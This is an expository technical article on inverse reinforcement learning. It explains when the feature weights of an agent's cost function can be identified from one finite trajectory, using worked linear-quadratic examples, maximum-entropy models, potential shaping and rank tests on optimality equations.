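# Identifying the weights of a cost function from one finite trajectory in inverse reinforcement learning

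## Inferring a cost function from one observed run

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent, such as a driver or a robot arm, is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. In the most common form of the problem, the observer lists quantities the agent may care about, such as effort or distance from a target, and assumes that the agent minimises a weighted sum of them. The observer then only has to find the weights. Most methods estimate them from many records of the same behaviour, and some start from the agent's complete rule for choosing actions. A single run of limited length provides much less information, but it is sometimes enough to determine the weights.

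### The forward problem

Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step a state x(k), a list of n numbers such as joint angles and speeds, describes the system. The agent picks an input u(k+1), a list of m numbers such as motor torques, and the dynamics f carry the system to its next state:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k+1))

A trajectory is the sequence of states and inputs from one run, and its horizon, T, is the last step. Each input here has the same time index as the state it produces. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) uses this convention, which keeps later formulas short.

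To compare trajectories the agent needs a cost. Each candidate cost term is a feature φᵢ, a known function of state and input (squared torque, for instance). The total cost adds the features up along the run, each multiplied by its weight:

J = Σ [w₁φ₁(x(k), u(k)) + … + wᵣφᵣ(x(k), u(k))], summed over k = 1, …, T

The weights determine how the agent trades one feature against another. If w₂ is four times w₁, the agent will accept up to four more units of the first feature to save one unit of the second. Writers on reinforcement learning usually describe the agent as maximising a reward, which is the negative of the cost.

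The forward problem is to find the inputs that minimise J, given the dynamics, the weights and the starting state. In the running example, the state is one number and each input is added to it, so x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k+1). The two features are x² and u², both weights are 1, the run starts at x(0) = 1, and the horizon is very long. The cost therefore penalises both distance from zero and large inputs. The table gives the cost of four rules the agent could follow. The last column gives the cost of the same behaviour when the weight on u² is 4.

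| Rule for the input | Sum of x² | Sum of u² | Cost, weights 1 and 1 | Cost, weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 × state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| −0.618 × state | 0.171 | 0.447 | 0.618 | 1.960 |
| −0.5 × state | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.667 |
| −0.390 × state | 0.591 | 0.243 | 0.834 | 1.562 |

With equal weights, the second rule is the best possible, even counting rules not in the table. With weights 1 and 4, the best is the last rule, which approaches zero more slowly. These factors are usually found with the Riccati recursion, the standard tool for linear dynamics with quadratic costs, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain in detail in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Byström, Lystad and Nyman showed in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (2010) that for equal weights and an endless run, the factor is one over the golden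 ratio.

So different weights can produce visibly different behaviour. That gives an observer some hope of reasoning backwards.

### The inverse problem

The inverse problem is to infer the weights from observed behaviour. It has two names because two fields came to it separately. Control engineers were calling it inverse optimal control by the mid-1960s. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, described it as working the optimisation problem backwards, by assuming that a given way of controlling a system is the best one and then computing in what sense it could be. Machine learning researchers later took up the problem as inverse reinforcement learning, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

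The distinction between "inverse reinforcement learning" and "inverse optimal control" is not entirely settled. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish them and describe inverse optimal control as learning the agent's map from states to actions. Jin and colleagues treat the terms as synonyms. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues in effect did the same, using one term in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) and the other in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. The choice of term matters little when the goal is to find a set of weights on known features.

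Roboticists pose the problem because a good cost function is hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of driving, where it is difficult to specify exactly how a driver trades off many considerations. A robot could instead copy an expert's actions directly, but this fails in unfamiliar places. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If it has only memorised the turns, it has no guidance at a junction the expert never reached, whereas a robot that has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs can plan its own route. A cost function may also work for a machine with a different body, for which the expert's exact movements would be wrong. The best-known early success was in helicopter flight. Arora and Doshi recount that researchers learned an expert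 pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

Researchers also infer cost functions to understand human movement. People reach and walk in regular ways, which suggests that they may be minimising something. Obermayer and Muckler asked what criterion people optimise when steering vehicles and tracking targets, if they perform optimally. They applied their method to other researchers' published mathematical models of human operators. The results were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea of an optimising operator. Later researchers asked similar questions about walking and arm movements. This work continues in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on arm reaching, and *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement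 Learning* (2026), on human motion.

Sometimes the observer wants to know another agent's preferences only to predict its behaviour. In an example from Arora and Doshi, a self-driving car merging onto a crowded motorway does better if it can estimate how the driver alongside weighs speed against safety.

These projects differ in how much behaviour the observer sees. Obermayer and Muckler began from a complete control law, which fixes the agent's response in every state. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms also need the entire policy. A single trajectory shows the agent's choices only in the states it visited. Even a complete policy does not determine the reward by itself (all-zero weights make any behaviour optimal), so it is not obvious that one trajectory should ever be enough to identify the weights.

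### Two models of how the agent behaves

To infer weights from behaviour, an observer must assume something about how the two are connected. Two main assumptions appear in the literature, and they lead to quite different mathematics.

The first assumption is that the agent optimises exactly. Jin and colleagues assume only local optimality, which means that no small change to the inputs, together with the change it causes in the trajectory, lowers the cost. This is reasonable for a nonlinear system such as a robot arm, where a trajectory can have a lower cost than all its neighbours but a higher cost than some very different movement. In the running example, local and global optimality coincide because the cost is a bowl-shaped function of the inputs with a single lowest point. Under exact optimality, any proposed weights either fit the observed trajectory or don't, and the observer's task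 is to find the set of weights that fit.

Real drivers and real arms are never exactly optimal, and the second model allows for that. It is the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. For dynamics without randomness, and in terms of cost, the probability that an agent with weights w produces the trajectory τ is

p(τ | w) = exp(−J(τ)) / Z(w)

where J(τ) is the weighted cost of τ, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(−J) over all the trajectories that the agent could have taken. For continuous inputs the sum becomes an integral and p a probability density. Trajectories of equal cost are equally probable, and probability falls exponentially as cost rises.

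The exponential form follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Abbeel and Ng had proposed that a learner should match the expert's expected features, meaning the average total of each feature along a run. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, a learner who matches them performs exactly as well as the expert. However, many distributions over trajectories achieve the match, and some favour particular paths without support from the data. Ziebart and colleagues therefore chose the matching distribution with the greatest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond the match. This distribution is the exponential above, and its weights are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match.

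A small road map in the maximum-entropy paper shows how its model differs from a rival that assigns probabilities one decision at a time. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, while the other two share a road at first and split later. Under the rival model, a driver picks at random at each fork, and so takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

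In the running example, the rule that jumps straight to zero has a cost of 1 and the best rule has a cost of 0.618, so under the model the best trajectory is only e^0.382, or about 1.47, times as probable as the jump. If both weights were 10 instead of 1, the ratio would be about 46. The overall size of the weights therefore determines how closely the agent follows the lowest-cost trajectory.

Random dynamics complicate the formula because the path depends on chance as well as the agent's choices. Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponential by the probabilities of the observed transitions. They justified this approximation by assuming that the randomness has little effect on the agent's decisions. In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and others introduced a version that treats the agent's choices one at a time, each made without knowledge of future chance events.

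In the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested their original model on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS receivers in 25 cabs recorded over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks, and the researchers described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They fitted the weights to about 1,850 trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. This is good evidence that the model predicts routes, but weaker evidence that the weights are right, because the performance guarantee behind feature matching holds whatever weights the driver really has. That guarantee is enough for imitating a driver, but learning what the driver cares about is a harder problem, especially from one trip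 instead of 1,850.

Under exact optimality, a single observed step can permanently rule out a set of weights. The maximum-entropy model instead gives every possible trajectory a nonzero probability under every weight vector, so a trajectory can only make some weights more likely than others, and the observer has to check how sharply the likelihood peaks.

### What the observer of one trajectory knows

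In the basic case, the observer knows the dynamics f, sees the states and inputs without error, and has a list of candidate features. Jin and colleagues require this list to contain every feature that matters to the agent, but it may also contain others, whose true weight is zero. A cautious observer can therefore start with a long list, although each extra feature adds an unknown weight. The observer doesn't know the weights and often doesn't know the horizon either. An observer who stops watching before the agent has finished may not know how much longer the run lasted.

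Here is what such an observer would see in the running example:

| Step k | Input u(k) | State x(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | −0.618 | 0.382 |
| 2 | −0.236 | 0.146 |

The five numbers in this table are partly redundant. Each input is the difference between two neighbouring states, so anyone who knows the dynamics could calculate the inputs from the states. The second step also closely resembles the first, since −0.236 is again −0.618 times the state before it. The numbers also don't show how long the horizon is. Byström and colleagues solved the same problem for a run of only six steps, starting from −1 instead of 1, and their first three states and first two inputs match these to three decimals, apart from the reversed signs.

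Suppose someone has these numbers, the rule x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k+1) and the two features x² and u², and assumes that the agent behaved optimally. Can they work out that the agent gave both features the same weight?

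## What it means for weights to be identifiable

In the running example the answer is yes, as long as the observer knows that the horizon is very long and wants only the ratio of the two weights. Let r be the weight on u² divided by the weight on x², and let g be the factor in the agent's rule, so that each input is −g times the state. For an endless run the best factor is g = 2/(1 + √(1 + 4r)). Solving for r gives

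r = (1 − g)/g²

The recorded inputs have g = 0.618, so r = 1 and the two weights are equal. This inference works because each ratio of weights gives a different factor. If two ratios gave the same factor, nobody could use these records to tell them apart.

### A map from weights to data

Solving the forward problem defines a map from weights to behavioural data. The weights are identifiable if this map is injective, meaning that different weights always give different data. This is almost never true, because some changes to the weights cannot affect behaviour, so a usable definition has to specify which changes to ignore. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) does this by choosing an equivalence relation on rewards, for example by treating two rewards as equivalent if they differ by a constant. A model is identifiable up to that relation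 if two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they are equivalent.

When injectivity fails, a better algorithm does not help. If two rewards give the data the same distribution, no estimator can distinguish them (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). More data of the same kind may not help either, since several rewards often fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022).

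The answer also depends on what the observer has as data:

- The full policy is the agent's response in every state and at every time.
- The law of trajectories is the probability of every possible run from the given starting states.
- One realised trajectory is a single run, with its particular states and inputs.

The policy contains slightly more information than the law, because the law carries none about states that the system never reaches. For maximum-entropy agents, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards give the same policy everywhere exactly when they differ by potential shaping, an ambiguity explained below. Two rewards that give the same law can also differ in any way on state-input pairs that occur with probability zero.

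How much information a single trajectory lacks depends on the model of behaviour. If the agent optimises exactly, the dynamics are deterministic and the best trajectory from a given start is unique, the law puts all its probability on that trajectory. Further runs from the same start would then add no information to one complete, noiseless run. For data of this kind, identifiability is defined relative to the recorded trajectories. Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, fix a set of recorded trajectories and treat two candidate explanations as equivalent if both generate exactly those states and inputs. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025), which mainly considers a single optimal trajectory, uses much the same definition.

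Under the maximum-entropy model, one trajectory is a single draw from a distribution over trajectories, and it never strictly excludes any weights. A single draw may therefore leave the weights uncertain even when the full distribution identifies them exactly.

### Identifiability and precision

Injectivity concerns only whether perfect data would determine the weights. Real measurements have errors, and the same small error can barely change the estimate for one agent but make it useless for another. Suppose the observer in the running example measures g with an error of 1%. If the true r is 1, the estimate of r is off by just under 4%. Now suppose r is 0.01, so that large inputs add almost nothing to the agent's cost. The true factor is then 0.990. A reading 1% too low gives r = 0.0205, about twice the true value, and a reading 1% too high gives a slightly negative r, which makes no sense.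 Both ratios are identifiable, but when r is small, quite different ratios produce almost the same factor, so the observer needs an extremely accurate record to distinguish them.

Yu and colleagues measure this effect for linear dynamics with quadratic costs. They hold the overall scale of the cost fixed, consider every change of unit size in the remaining weights, and compute how badly each change violates the conditions for optimality. The smallest violation is their index. A positive index means that no other cost of the assumed form fits, but if the index is tiny, some wrong cost nearly fits and their bounds on the estimation error loosen rapidly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make a similar point in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Their uniqueness results come down to solving linear equations, and they note that a unique solution is of limited practical use when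 small errors in the estimated policy cause large errors in the solution.

### Scale, redundant features and the zero cost

The simplest ambiguity is scale. An exactly optimal agent with weights 1 and 1 behaves just like one with weights 10 and 10, because multiplying every trajectory's cost by ten does not change which has the lowest cost. This ambiguity does little harm, since the trade-offs between features stay the same. Researchers usually remove it by fixing the scale by convention. Yu and colleagues, for instance, fix the sum of the diagonal entries of the input-cost matrix.

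The scale of the weights does matter under the maximum-entropy model, where larger weights keep the agent closer to the lowest-cost trajectory. The scale is then identifiable in principle, but only because the formula exp(−J) fixes how cost translates into probability. If the formula included an unknown multiplier on J, the data could determine only the product of the multiplier and the weights.

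Redundant features cause a different kind of ambiguity. Suppose the observer adds a third feature that equals 1 at every step. Over a fixed horizon of T steps, it adds T times its weight to the cost of every trajectory, so its weight has no effect on behaviour under either model. (If the agent could choose when to stop, the weight would matter, because each extra step would add it to the total cost.) Or suppose the third feature is x² + u². The weights (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (½, ½, ½) then describe exactly the same cost function, so even an observer who knows that function completely can't single out one set of weights as correct. Dropping one of the features removes the ambiguity.

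The all-zero cost is a bigger problem under exact optimality because it makes any behaviour optimal, as does a constant cost. Observers have to rule these out by assumption, for example by fixing one weight at 1. Cao and colleagues point out that it is also easy to construct less trivial costs that fit any behaviour, by rewarding only the action the agent was seen to take in each state. Choosing a short list of features in advance gives some protection against this. An observer who looked at the run first could add "squared distance from the observed path" to the list and explain any run.

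Kim and colleagues argue that a constant reward cannot explain all behaviour under the maximum-entropy model, so it is misleading to cite the zero cost, as people often do, as proof that the whole inverse problem is hopeless. When all weights are zero and the dynamics are deterministic, the model predicts that every trajectory is equally probable, and data can contradict that prediction.

### Potential shaping

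Potential shaping is harder to spot. It takes any function of the state, called a potential, and adds the change in that potential over each step to the step's cost. When the costs are summed, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total changes only by the final potential minus the initial one. Cao and colleagues trace the idea to a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed that such additions leave the optimal policies unchanged in any environment.

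Consider an object that moves along a line, with position x1 and velocity x2. The input changes the velocity:

x1(k+1) = x1(k) + x2(k)

x2(k+1) = x2(k) + u(k+1)

Take x1² as the potential. Its change over one step is

x1(k+1)² − x1(k)² = 2·x1(k)·x2(k) + x2(k)²

The right-hand side has the form of a cost on position and velocity, and its sum over k = 1, …, T is x1(T+1)² − x1(1)², where x1(T+1) is the position to which the final velocity would carry the object. No input can influence x1(1), because an input changes the velocity first and the position one step later. The agent's choices therefore affect the sum only through the final position and velocity.

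Suppose the agent minimises the sum of x1² + u², while the observer's list of features is x1², x1·x2, x2² and u². The true weights are (1, 0, 0, 1). The weights (1, 2c, c, 1) add c times the combination above, for some positive number c. Over an endless run, both costs lead the agent to bring the object to rest at zero, so the added terms sum to −c·x1(1)² whatever path the agent takes. Behaviour is therefore identical for every such c, even though the weight vectors are not multiples of one another. When c = 1, for example, the cost on the state is (x1 + x2)², which is the squared position one step later. Over an endless run, the agent behaves the same whether the cost counts each position when the object reaches it or one step earlier.

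Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, use this system as an example. They study agents that minimise a long-run average cost, with linear dynamics and a fixed cost on inputs. They prove that the cost on the state is ambiguous exactly when the current input cannot affect the next value of some nonzero quadratic function of the state, provided the altered cost and the resulting cost-to-go remain nonnegative. Squared position is such a function in this system. The running example has no such function, because the input acts on the single state immediately.

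Shaping is a problem only when the features on the list can express it, so the running example could still become ambiguous with a different list. If the observer added x·u to x² and u², the ambiguity would appear because the combination 2·x·u − u² would equal the change in x² over the step that produced the state.

When the horizon is finite and the end point is free, meaning the agent may finish anywhere, changing c changes the best inputs. Suppose the object starts at position 0 with velocity 1 and the horizon is two steps. With c = 0, the best inputs are −1 and 0. With c = 1, they are −1.25 and −0.25, because the cost now also includes x1(3)² and the agent brakes harder to reduce it. If the task fixed the final position and velocity, x1(3) would be the same for every allowed trajectory, and c would again have no effect on the best inputs.

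Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, prove a general version. For linear dynamics x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k+1), the optimal input is a matrix of gains times the current state, and on a finite horizon the gains change from step to step. Their theorem assumes that:

- the observer knows A and B, A is invertible and the columns of B are linearly independent;
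- the inputs can steer the state anywhere (the system is controllable);
- the cost on inputs is the plain sum of their squares, and the final state carries no cost;
- the run has at least n + 2 time points, where n is the number of state variables.

The gains at all steps then determine the cost matrix for the state uniquely. The proof works backwards from the end of the run. If two cost matrices gave the same gains, the difference between their costs-to-go could not affect the input at any step. Both costs-to-go are zero at the end, so the difference just before the end depends only on the difference between the matrices. Each earlier step restricts the difference between the matrices further, and in a controllable system these restrictions eventually force it to be zero. This proof does not apply to an endless run, which has no final step to start from.

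The result depends on knowing how the agent values the final state. Yu and colleagues show that, in continuous time and with fewer inputs than states, a change in the terminal cost can exactly cancel the boundary term. An observer who doesn't know the terminal cost therefore loses the extra information that the finite horizon provided. They avoid this problem by assuming that the terminal cost is a known multiple of the running cost on the state.

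### What a complete policy determines

Several theorems describe the best case, in which the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. They assume a maximum-entropy agent that chooses one input at a time, and known dynamics with finitely many states and inputs. They are stated for rewards, so the signs change for costs.

Cao and colleagues begin with an endless run in which future rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ below 1 for each step. Let π(u|x) be the probability that the agent picks input u in state x, and let β be a known number that sets how random its choices are. Choose any function v of the state. Exactly one reward has π as its optimal policy and v as its value function, which gives the total that the agent can expect from each state onwards, including a bonus for randomness:

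reward(x, u) = β·log π(u|x) + v(x) − γ·(expected v at the next state)

The policy shows how attractive each input is, but not how much of that comes from the immediate reward and how much from the state the input leads to. With 10 states and 5 inputs, for example, there are 50 unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, which leaves the 10 values of v undetermined.

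The researchers tried an example of exactly this size, with a discount factor of 0.95 and six random starting guesses. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly and did not match the true reward. (Adding the policy for a second discount factor did recover it, up to a constant.)

A finite horizon again makes the reward easier to identify, provided the reward is the same function at every step. If the reward may change over time, it can still be identified only up to shaping, because the potential can change too. For a constant reward function and a known terminal reward, Cao and colleagues prove that the policy determines the reward up to an added constant under two conditions. First, from the starting state, the agent must be able to reach every state at the last decision time. Second, it must be able to divide its time among the states in enough different ways. Each sequence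 of inputs gives a list of the expected (discounted) time in each state, and with N states, N of these lists must be linearly independent. If only the first condition holds, the reward remains ambiguous.

In one of their examples, state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. Without discounting, three of the possible seven-state paths from A have visit counts for (A, B, C) of (3, 2, 2), (3, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 0). These vectors are linearly independent, so the second condition holds.

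Kim and colleagues start from the probability distribution over trajectories and treat the problem in two stages. Their first theorem shows that if the dynamics are deterministic and there is a single starting state, this distribution determines the total reward of every possible trajectory, up to one shared constant. This follows from the formula p = exp(−J)/Z, since the logarithm of the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities is the difference between their costs.

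When the cost is a weighted sum of features, the law identifies the weights if no nonzero combination of features has the same total on every possible trajectory. This condition fails if a feature is constant, if the features are linearly dependent, or if they include a shaping term whose boundary values cannot vary.

The second stage goes from totals to the reward of each step, and the layout of the environment matters here. If a piece on a chessboard must move to an adjacent square every turn, it alternates between black and white squares. Adding one unit of reward to every white square and subtracting one from every black square therefore changes the total of every run from a given start by the same amount, so the change can't be detected from behaviour.

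Kim and colleagues show that such regular cycles are the only obstacle when the agent can get from any state-input pair to any other. If the lengths of the possible loops have no common divisor greater than 1, a long enough horizon identifies the reward up to a constant. A horizon of 2T₀ is enough if the agent can reach every pair from some initial pair in exactly T₀ steps. Letting the piece stay where it is would satisfy the divisor condition, since that creates a loop of length 1. For inferring what a mouse values from its route through a maze, Kim and colleagues suggest a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

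Their first theorem does not extend to all random dynamics. For example, if the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, an agent that greatly prefers one state behaves exactly like an indifferent one.

In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) turned the question into a rank test that also covers random dynamics. They write the optimality conditions for a finite horizon as one linear system in the rewards and the value function at each time, keeping only the equations for states the agent can reach. They then find every change in the reward that some change in the value function can offset. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these reward changes form a one-dimensional space containing only the constants. The test takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas checking the variety condition of Cao and colleagues takes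 time exponential in the horizon.

The same test works when the observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The observer then only needs to check for undetectable changes to the reward that are also weighted sums of those features. If no nonzero change like this exists, the policy determines the reward exactly, with no free constant. If the features are also linearly independent, the weights are unique.

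Shehab and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid with a horizon of 15. On the open grid, the reward was identifiable up to a constant. This was no longer true when the agent could not stay in place, as expected from the chessboard argument. It also failed when a wall forced an agent starting in the bottom left corner to travel up the left edge, because the rewards along the forced stretch could change freely. The researchers then assumed that the reward depended only on the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. With this restriction, the reward in the same walled grid was identifiable exactly for three of the four landmark placements they tried and up to a constant for the fourth, even though the wall still limited the agent's choices.

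### What one trajectory leaves out

These theorems assume the observer knows a policy or a law, which no single finite run provides. Cao and colleagues note that one run can reveal the policy if it never ends and keeps returning to every state, because the observer can count how often the agent picks each input in each state. On a finite horizon, the policy changes with time and each time step occurs only once per run, so the observer needs many runs. Shehab and colleagues leave the case of finitely many trajectories to future work.

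In a linear-quadratic problem, the optimal input is −K(t)x(t), where K(t) is the matrix of gains at time t. The observer sees the state x(t) and the product K(t)x(t), but not K(t). For the object on a line, K(t) has two entries, one for position and one for velocity, and the observer gets only one equation for them at each step of the run. If the object is at position 1 with velocity 0, the observer can work out the position entry from the input, but not the velocity entry. Yu and colleagues recover the whole matrix by combining several runs. Their formula requires the states at each time to span all n directions, which takes at least n runs. The running example doesn't have this problem because its state is a single number.

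A trajectory that doesn't reveal all the gains may not determine the weights. *3DIOC* (2024), which also works with linear systems, notes that cost matrices that are not multiples of each other may generate the same optimal trajectory. This happens with the object on a line if the two-step horizon and the weights (1, 2c, c, 1) stay the same but the object starts at position 1 with velocity 0. The best inputs are then −0.5 and 0 for every c ≥ 0. They make x1(3) zero, so the boundary term, which would otherwise distinguish the costs, is zero too. The theorem of Zhang, Umenberger and Hu applies to this problem (counting x(3), the run has the required four time points), so the full set of gains would separate c = 0 from c = 1, but this trajectory can't. A maximum-entropy agent with the same start would sometimes stray from the best path, with probabilities that depend on c, but a single run is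 only one sample of how it strays.

If the run starts at position 0 with velocity 1, however, the second input is −c/(1 + 3c), which has a different value for each c ≥ 0. If c is the only unknown, one two-step run determines it, even though the observer never sees a complete gain matrix.

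## Optimality equations from a complete trajectory

An observer with the whole trajectory can look for the weights on any list of features, not only for a single unknown such as c. If the agent is exactly optimal, no small change to any of its inputs would have lowered its cost. Each recorded input therefore gives a linear equation that the true weights must satisfy.

### From a trajectory to linear equations

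A change to one input also changes the states that follow, so it affects the cost at later steps as well. To keep track of this, Jin and colleagues treat the dynamics as constraints and add them to the cost, each with its own multiplier. The result is the Lagrangian:

L = J + Σ λ(k)ᵀ·[f(x(k−1), u(k)) − x(k)], summed over k = 1, …, T

The costate λ(k) is a vector of n multipliers, one for each state variable, and ᵀ denotes the transpose. On an optimal trajectory, λ(k) is the rate at which the cost from step k onwards changes with the state x(k).

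At a minimum, the derivatives of L with respect to every state and every input are zero. Writing this out takes four matrices per step. φx(k) and φu(k) contain the derivatives of the r features with respect to the state and the input. A(k) describes how x(k+1) responds to a small change in x(k), and B(k) how x(k) responds to a small change in u(k). For each step k,

φx(k)·w + A(k)ᵀ·λ(k+1) − λ(k) = 0 (derivative by the state)

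φu(k)·w + B(k)ᵀ·λ(k) = 0 (derivative by the input)

The observer can calculate all four matrices, because they depend only on known functions and recorded values. The unknowns are the weights and the costates, and they never multiply each other. The equations are therefore linear in the unknowns even if the dynamics and features are strongly nonlinear. (This would fail if the observer also had to find something inside a feature, such as an unknown exponent.)

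For a robot arm with four state variables, two inputs, five features and 100 steps, this gives 600 equations in 405 unknowns, of which 400 are costates. The observer can eliminate the costates by working backwards. Nothing happens after the last step, so λ(T+1) = 0. The state equation then gives λ(T) = φx(T)·w, which is a known matrix times the weights. Substituting this into the equation for step T−1 gives λ(T−1) in the same form, and so on back to the start. In general λ(k) = M(k)·w, where

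M(T+1) = 0 and M(k) = φx(k) + A(k)ᵀ·M(k+1)

Putting this into the input equation leaves only the weights:

[φu(k) + B(k)ᵀ·M(k)]·w = 0, for k = 1, …, T

Stacking these blocks gives one matrix, S, with a column for each feature and a row for each input at each step. The problem is now to find weights w that satisfy S·w = 0. For the robot arm, this is a system of 200 equations in five unknowns.

Each entry of S is the rate at which a feature's total over the trajectory changes when the agent slightly changes one input and the later states change accordingly. At the optimum, the weighted sum of these rates across features is zero for every input.

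The optimality equations change in two common cases. If the task fixes the final state, that constraint adds a multiplier, and the last costate becomes an unknown alongside the weights. If an input is at a limit, such as a motor's maximum torque, the agent might have done better by exceeding it, so the derivative with respect to that input need not be zero. Molloy, Ford and Perez (2020), in *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems*, leave out the input equations at such times but keep the state equations, which still link the costates before and after. They simulated an aircraft whose elevators were at their limits from step 6 to step 33, and recovered all five weights by step 35.

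### The running example

Let q be the weight on x² and r the weight on u² (here r is a weight, as in the earlier formula for the ratio, not the number of features). Suppose the agent from the running example, with q = r = 1, starts at 13 and has a horizon of three steps. These numbers make the best trajectory come out in whole numbers:

| Step k | Input u(k) | State x(k) | Change in sum of x² per unit of u(k) | Change in sum of u² per unit of u(k) |
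|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 5 | 16 | −16 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | 6 | −6 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The last two columns form the matrix S. The first input moves all three later states, so raising it changes the sum of x² at a rate of 2·(5 + 2 + 1) = 16 and the sum of u² at a rate of 2·(−8) = −16. The first row therefore gives 16q − 16r = 0, so q = r, and the other two rows give the same result.

For this system, the observer can also eliminate the costates without going to the end of the run. The input equation is 2r·u(k) + λ(k) = 0, so each costate is −2r times the input at the same step. Putting this into the state equation, 2q·x(k) + λ(k+1) − λ(k) = 0, gives

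q·x(k) = r·(u(k+1) − u(k))

The original record had x(1) = 0.382, u(1) = −0.618 and u(2) = −0.236. The inputs differ by 0.382, so r/q = 0.382/0.382 = 1 and the weights are equal. The earlier calculation from the factor g assumed a very long horizon, but this one doesn't require knowing the horizon. It fails only if the state is zero, because both sides of the equation are then zero for any weights.

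Molloy and colleagues used the same system as a test, with true weights 1 and 5 and an initial state of 10. The first two inputs were −3.58 and −2.30, and the state between them was 6.42. The formula gives 6.42/1.28, or about 5.02, which differs from 5 because of rounding.

### When the equations determine the weights

The solutions of S·w = 0 form the kernel of S. If the agent was optimal and the list of features is complete, the kernel contains the true weights and all their multiples. The equations then determine the weights up to scale exactly when the kernel is one-dimensional, which for r features means that S has rank r − 1.

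If the rank is below r − 1, at least one other set of weights, not just a rescaling, also satisfies every equation. If the rank is r, only the all-zero weights satisfy them, which means that the agent was not optimal for any cost built from these features or that the measurements contain errors.

The object on a line shows what a larger kernel looks like. Its features are x1², x1·x2, x2² and u², where x1 is position and x2 is velocity. For a start at position 1 with velocity 0 and a horizon of two steps, the best inputs were −0.5 and 0 for all the weights (1, 2c, c, 1) with c ≥ 0. The matrix S for this run is:

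| Input | x1² | x1·x2 | x2² | u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(1) | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| u(2) | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

Its kernel is spanned by (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1, 0), so it contains (1, 2c, c, 1) for every c. The observer can therefore detect the ambiguity by applying the rank test to the record, without having to think of potential shaping.

Two equations in four weights leave a kernel of dimension at least two. Suppose the object starts at position 0 with velocity 1 instead, and the true c is 0. The kernel is then spanned by (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0), because the first input stops the object and the velocity is zero at both steps. That run identified c earlier only because the observer already knew that the weights had the form (1, 2c, c, 1). Without that knowledge, these equations allow any weight on x2².

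### What first-order equations miss

Derivatives are also zero at maxima and at saddle points, where some changes to the inputs raise the cost and others lower it. In the simplest case, if w solves the equations, so does −w, which makes the agent's best trajectory locally the worst. Observers usually exclude −w by requiring a positive weight on some feature, such as effort.

A less obvious failure occurs when neither sign of the weights makes the run a minimum. In the running example's system, suppose a three-step run starts at 1 and has inputs 0, −1 and −1, which give the states 1, 0 and −1. The equations have a one-dimensional kernel, spanned by (−1, 1). With these weights, the agent would dislike effort and like being far from zero, and the run would cost 0. But changing the first input from 0 to 1 moves the states to 2, 1 and 0 and lowers the cost to −2. With the opposite weights, (1,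 −1), the run again costs 0, and inputs of 1, −2 and −1 lower the cost to −1. The run therefore passes the rank test, but no nonzero weights on these two features make it optimal.

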